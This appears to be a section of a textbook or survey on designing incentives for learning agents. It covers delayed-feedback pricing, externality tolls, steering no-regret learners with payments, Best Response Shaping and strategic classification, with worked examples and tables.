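A patient agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would after deployment. In the lever game, for example, A may refuse to pull during a trial if it expects the designer to respond by raising the payment.

An agent can also behave well in a trial so that the designer adopts a rule the agent can exploit later. Suppose a seller tries the bisecting rule for 100 rounds and will return to a fixed price of 0.5 if the trial goes badly. A patient buyer with a value of 0.8 could answer honestly in the trial and earn 5.2, which is 72.4 less than the 77.6 it would earn by rejecting the first three offers. Once the seller has adopted the rule, the buyer can reject the first three offers in every 100-round sale and earn 77.6 each time, instead of 30 at the fixed price. If the buyer does not discount future earnings, two such sales more than make up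 for the loss in the trial. The seller would earn 74 in the trial and nothing in the later sales.

Deng's second condition does not remove this motive, because even if past bids have no effect within the mechanism, the designer still uses the trial's result to decide whether to adopt it. The designer can weaken the motive by testing on agents whose owners will not take part later, and by making trial rounds look like ordinary ones. It can also keep recording its own payoff and the agents' payoffs after deployment. If its payoff drops below every test result while the agents' payoffs rise, and costs and the environment have not changed, the agents have probably found a response that the tests missed or that they had held back.

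## Designing incentives that need less knowledge of the learner

Testing can reveal that a mechanism depends on its training agents, but it doesn't remove that dependence. Two small corrections described earlier are nudging, which pays slightly more than the calculated minimum, and telling agents what their other actions would have earned, which keeps coupled learners from colluding. Four other methods go further and replace a detailed model of the learner with a weaker assumption, such as a limit on its patience or regret. All of them require extra time, money or information.

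### Waiting before using what an agent reveals

A patient agent misleads a designer because its current behaviour affects what the designer offers later. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) weaken this motive by requiring the designer's choice in each round to depend only on what the agent did at least d rounds earlier.

Suppose the agent's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1 and its discount factor is γ. What it does now cannot affect its payoffs until d rounds later, and everything it could earn from then on is worth at most

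γᵈ + γᵈ⁺¹ + … = γᵈ / (1 − γ)

The agent will therefore never give up more than this today to mislead the designer. To keep the amount below a tolerance ε, it is enough to wait

d = T_γ ln(T_γ / ε)

rounds, rounded up. Here T_γ = 1/(1 − γ), the agent's total discount weight over a long interaction. For a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives these delays:

| Discount factor | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|
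| 0.5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 11,513 |

The delay grows slightly faster than T_γ. If the agent does not discount, no fixed delay is long enough, which is consistent with the limit on pricing against buyers who do not discount.

The designer can still earn something while it waits. In the pricing rule of Haghtalab and colleagues, the seller keeps a range for the buyer's value and offers the midpoint as a price once. It then charges a low, safe price for the length of the delay. To allow for small lies, it cuts a quarter off the range after each answer, instead of half as in bisection.

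For the buyer with a value of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, the first two delays last 37 and 40 rounds, and the safe price is zero in both. This makes the method a poor choice for short relationships. Over 100 rounds the seller earns only about 6.8, compared with 38.6 under the monotone rule and 50 at a fixed price of 0.5. The method suits long relationships because over 10,000 rounds the seller loses less than 300 of the 8,000 that an honest buyer would pay at the best fixed price.

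This method also works outside pricing, for example in a security game, where a defender divides its guards among n targets and an attacker then picks one. Haghtalab and colleagues' defender has a total regret of roughly n(log T + T_γ) over T rounds. A cruder method, which works for any problem, is to run d copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives its feedback before its next turn. But this can multiply the regret by d.

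A designer who does not know how patient the agent is can run several searches in parallel, with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The agent may lie in the fast searches but has little reason to lie in the slow ones. The designer drops the fastest searches until the ranges from the rest overlap, then acts on the overlap. In security games, this multiplies the regret by about log T.

Delay protects against deliberate deception but not mistakes. If the buyer rejects the first offer of 0.5 by accident, perhaps while exploring, the top of the seller's range falls to 0.75 and the price can never rise above that. The designer must also avoid using the answers early, so Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that holds them back.

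### Charging agents for the harm they cause others

Maheshwari and colleagues, whose slow updates came up earlier, also change what the designer reacts to. Each player i chooses an amount xᵢ at a private cost ℓᵢ(x), and an operator wants to minimise a social cost Φ(x). One more unit of xᵢ may cost society more than it costs the player. The difference is the player's *externality*:

eᵢ(x) = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ

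The operator charges pᵢ per unit. After each round it moves the charge a fraction β of the way towards the externality it has just observed:

pᵢ ← (1 − β) pᵢ + β eᵢ(x)

If the players' actions and the charges both stop changing, pᵢ equals eᵢ, so each player's own marginal cost plus the charge equals the marginal social cost. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that Φ is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum, and the players' equilibrium must be at that minimum. The update formula has no term for how the players learn.

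Their road example shows the advantage over a more obvious method, which adjusts each toll according to its effect on the social cost. One unit of traffic divides between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals its share of the traffic. An even split gives an average travel time of 1/2, while putting everyone on one road gives 1. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone takes the road with the lower toll. A small change in either toll then moves nobody, so the obvious method finds no effect and stops adjusting the tolls.

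On these roads the externality equals the traffic, so the other method keeps adjusting the tolls. If the tolls start at 2 and 0, traffic settles before each update, and β is 0.1, the gap between the tolls falls from 2 to 1.7, 1.43, 1.19 and then 0.97, when some drivers switch roads. Both tolls then converge to 1/2.

The proof that the charges reach a good resting point requires more than the conditions on the players' learning. Strategies and charges must also stay within bounds, and the charges must settle if players were always at equilibrium. Maheshwari and colleagues verified convergence from any starting point for a class of games with quadratic costs, provided that the players' effects on one another are symmetric and not too strong. For general road networks, they proved convergence only for tolls that start close to the optimum, under a further condition on the routes that drivers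 use.

Progress can also be slow. In round k, the theorem allows step sizes of 1/k^0.6 for the players and 1/k for the operator. With these choices, the operator's steps are 40 times smaller than the players' after 10,000 rounds.

The operator also needs to know marginal costs. On roads, it can work out the externality from traffic counts and how travel times respond to traffic. In some energy systems, each player's private cost depends only on its own consumption and cancels out of the formula. In other settings, the operator may have to ask the players about their costs, and they could gain by lying.

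The players in this model respond to current charges and do not try to influence later ones. This assumption is reasonable for a single driver, who is too small to affect a toll. But a company with a large fleet might send some of its vans on a detour for a month to lower the toll on the road it prefers.

### Steering learners to a better equilibrium

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) assume less about learning. A mediator knows the game, but all it knows about how the players choose is an upper limit on each one's regret. It tries to steer them to a particular equilibrium, and can add payments but not impose fines.

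In a Stag Hunt where each player earns 0.6 if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter earns nothing, and a hare hunter always earns 0.5, players who start out hunting hare tend to keep doing so. The mediator offers a stag hunter 1.01 if the other player hunts hare and 0.01 if the other also hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns 1.01 or 0.61, both more than 0.5, so it is dominant, and a player with low regret must hunt stag in nearly every round. Once both players do so, the mediator pays each of them only 0.01. The larger payment resembles the 11.1 in the lever game, which the designer offers but never has to pay.

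The same method works whenever players move once and simultaneously, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and no player randomises in the target equilibrium. The mediator pays each player who takes their equilibrium action α if everyone else does too, and 1 + α if someone else does not. The extra 1 makes up for any harm the others' deviations could cause, and α makes the equilibrium action strictly better than deviating.

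With a smaller α, compliance costs less but the reason to comply is weaker. For n players with regret of at most R(T), Zhang and colleagues set α to √(4nR(T)/T). They proved that the average payment to each player, and the gap between actual play and the target, are then at most 2α. For two players and a regret limit of √T, the guarantee looks like this:

| Rounds | Limit on average payment per player | Limit on total payment per player |
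|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 180,000 |
| 100 million | 0.06 | 5.7 million |

The average payment shrinks to zero, but the total keeps growing. Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough, because the limit on the players' regret grows with the number of rounds, T, which lets them make more mistakes in longer games until the budget runs out. In their counterexample, the players stay in the worse of two equilibria whenever the payments leave it stable. When the payments make it unstable, the players choose actions that cost the mediator more than 1/2 per round, so a budget of 10 can pay for at most 20 such rounds. The players follow the payments for the first 100 rounds. After that, they are in the bad equilibrium in all but at most 20 rounds, however long the game lasts, and their regret never exceeds 2√T.

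Steering with vanishing payments also works only if the target is already an equilibrium without them. In the lever game, the only such equilibrium has both agents standing at a closed door, so a designer who wants agent A to pull the lever must keep paying at least 1 per pull.

Games with several moves are harder, because the mediator may see only the moves that players make and not what they would have done in other situations. In that case, no constant cap on the payment per round works for every game. Steering succeeds if the cap can grow with the number of rounds, T, but the guaranteed bound on the average payment shrinks only as T^(−1/8), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds. The problem may be easier in practice. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with CFR+, a learning algorithm for games with hidden information, and a cap of 8 or less was enough in most of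 the games they tried.

Low regret is still an assumption about learning, and patient players can do better by violating it. In the Stag Hunt above, suppose the two players take turns hunting hare. In each round the stag hunter collects 1.01 and the other earns 0.5, so each player averages 0.755, compared with 0.61 if both comply. The mediator now pays 1.01 per round instead of 0.02. A player could gain 0.11 once by hunting stag out of turn, but if this ends the arrangement, it is not worthwhile when the discount factor is above 0.275. Both players have high regret by the usual measure, since always hunting stag against the other's alternating moves would have earned 0.81, but they still earn more than two players without regret would.

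Related work assumes less about the game. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) uses payments and signals to learn the payoffs of any no-regret agents, which is difficult because past payments keep affecting the agents' behaviour. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) steers large populations when the mediator knows neither the agents' rewards nor how their situation changes over time. The mediator pays more than it would under a baseline that only stabilises the target, but the extra payment per round shrinks to zero.

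Other researchers relax the assumptions about the agents. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Liu and Ratliff, whose incentives achieve nearly the lowest possible regret for agents that keep their own estimates and may explore in any way they like. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) leaves steering budget limits and agents with longer memories to future work.

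### Training against an opponent that responds well

When the designer's strategy is a neural network, a theorem may not be available, but the designer can still choose which opponents to train it against. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) starts from a weakness of LOLA and its later version, POLA. Both look only a few of the opponent's learning steps ahead, so an opponent that keeps optimising for longer may exploit them.

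Best Response Shaping (BRS) trains a second network, called the *detective*, to earn as much as possible against whatever policy it faces. To find out how a policy behaves, the detective simulates short continuations of the game. In each simulation it tries one action, then moves at random, and records how much it earns. Because the detective's moves depend on the agent's policy, the agent's gradient can include the effect of a policy change on the detective's response. The designer discards the detective after training.

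In a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, an exact search over future moves replaced the detective, and the agents learned tit-for-tat. In the larger experiment, a Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, Aghajohari and colleagues tested the trained agents against Monte Carlo tree search, which approximates a best response by simulating many continuations before each move. The search always cooperated with BRS agents, but against POLA agents it earned more by sometimes defecting than it would have by always cooperating.

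| Agent's average return | BRS | POLA | Agent that always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Against an opponent that always defects | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

BRS agents cooperate with one another better than POLA agents do, but defend themselves less well against constant defection. The tree-search result is stronger evidence than a rematch with the detective would be, because it comes from play against a different kind of opponent. But it rests on only three training runs of BRS and six of POLA, in a two-player game. Aghajohari and colleagues say that an extension to more players is not straightforward.

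An agent trained only against a best responder can come to depend on facing one. Aghajohari and colleagues also trained each agent against itself. Without this step, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma defected in the first round and then copied the opponent, so two of them would defect forever. In the Coin Game, the agents learned to extort opponents that were rational enough to put up with some defection. A designer who tunes payments only on perfect responders could make a similar mistake by paying the bare minimum.

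### Choosing between the remedies

The table adds a fixed rule with a dominant strategy for comparison, such as the contract that pays A to pull the lever.

| Remedy | What it assumes about agents | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule with a dominant strategy | They find and play the dominant action | The same outcome with all such agents | Any gain from adapting to the agents |
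| Delayed feedback | They discount the future and otherwise respond almost optimally | Average regret vanishes over a long interaction | Slow learning, especially with patient agents |
| Externality payments | They settle at a unique equilibrium for any fixed payments | Every resting point is socially optimal | Information on marginal costs, and slow changes |
| Steering | Their regret stays within a known limit | Play approaches the target and average payments vanish | Knowledge of the game, and an unbounded total budget |
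| Best Response Shaping | The opponent responds almost optimally | No theorem, only test results | Training a second network |

A designer should choose a mechanism based on what it can find out. A platform that knows its sellers' costs may need only a fixed rule. A road operator knows little about individual drivers but can count cars, so externality payments suit it. If the concern is a few large, patient participants, delay addresses their motive directly, whereas the theories of steering and externality payments do not cover them.

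None of these guarantees covers every plausible kind of learner. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, predicts that new versions of equilibrium and incentive compatibility for learning agents will appear over the next five years. It predicts with confidence that mechanisms for such agents will become a field of their own by 2030. It also forecasts general conditions for incentive compatibility over time, but with low confidence and not before 2030.

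### Mechanisms that keep adapting

A designer may be able to retrain the mechanism whenever new agents undermine it, instead of making it robust, if those agents differ only in how fast they learn. But patient agents can exploit the retraining itself, as the buyer did with the bisecting seller.

The problem also arises outside pricing. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) considers an employer who infers an agent's abilities from repeated dealings and does not suspect manipulation. An agent with long-term interests can influence its contracts by choosing what to reveal about the actions available to it. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) warns that a poor interim mechanism can immediately lead agents to lie or make little effort, which corrupts the data the designer uses to train the next mechanism. Second-price auctions are an exception because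 truthful bidding remains a dominant strategy within each round while the seller experiments.

Frequent retraining can also change who leads. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better result from a predictive model, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards to raise their credit scores. If either the model or people's behaviour changes much more slowly than the other, the slower side leads because the faster side adapts to it. A designer who updates the model much faster than people change their behaviour therefore follows them.

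This can happen even if the people have no foresight. Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week, while a spam filter retrains every few hours. The spammers judge each version by its clicks over the whole week, and for most of that week the filter has already adapted to it. By trial and error, they learn which emails cause the filter to change in the way that helps them most. Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-hailing drivers who log off together so that the platform raises fares, then log back on.

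Both sides can benefit when the agents lead. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' models, applicants have a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome equals this original feature plus noise. Each applicant can shift the feature by up to 2, and the designer predicts the outcome as θ times the shifted feature. If every applicant shifts by μ, the designer's best choice is θ = 1/(1 + μ²).

| | Shift μ | Weight θ | Applicants' gain, μθ | Designer's extra loss |
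|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Applicants lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the designer leads, applicants take θ as given and shift as far as they can, so the designer gives the feature little weight. When applicants lead, they learn that a large shift reduces θ, so they shift less. If they can shift by no more than 1, it makes no difference who leads.

This example is somewhat special because all applicants shift by the same amount, so a designer could cancel the shift entirely by adding a constant to its prediction. Zrnic and colleagues' result for logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, is more convincing because only the people with negative labels shift their features. The researchers proved that neither side is worse off when the agents lead. In simulations, both sides were strictly better off when the agents could shift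 far and positive labels were not too common.

In pricing, the two sides' interests conflict more directly. The patient buyer in effect leads the bisecting seller and pays nothing. A designer therefore has to consider what the agents would do if they could choose the designer's reaction. If that behavior would be harmful, the designer should update more slowly than the agents adapt, and slowly enough that patient agents gain little by waiting.

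The designer can also try to learn the agents' preferences while adjusting incentives. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Li (2026) does this for games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and proves that the estimates converge to the agents' true preferences despite noise in the agents' responses. Random noise averages out over time, but an agent that always acts as if it had other preferences could permanently bias the estimate.

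### When the designer also controls the agents

A designer has good reason to exploit a learning rule if it also chooses that rule. Suppose a company uses internal payments to coordinate its own warehouse robots. The payments are only bookkeeping, and the robots have no owner who would want to replace their software. The class C then contains a single learning rule, so D is zero by definition.

Such a company could even use spontaneous coupling, which led the Q-learners in the investment game to cooperate without incentive payments. The company would only add to its costs by preparing for learners it will never use.

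This reasoning stops applying once the learning rule can change. An engineer might upgrade the robots to update their estimates for all actions after each round, which would normally be an improvement but ends the cooperation in the investment game. The company might also start copying its best-performing robots, which can select for behaviour that the original rule would not have learned. It might open the warehouse to other firms' robots, or let customers set the robots' goals, in which case customers may enter false ones.

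Once agents have separate owners, each owner can choose a learning rule strategically. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (2025) studies a buyer who commits to a learning algorithm for the whole relationship without knowing whether the seller will adapt to the buyer's behaviour. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024), the learner chooses an algorithm that does well on average against a range of possible opponents, each responding optimally to that algorithm. The owner of a mean-based agent can make a similar choice, for example by switching to an agent that stops working when a free-fall contract stops paying.
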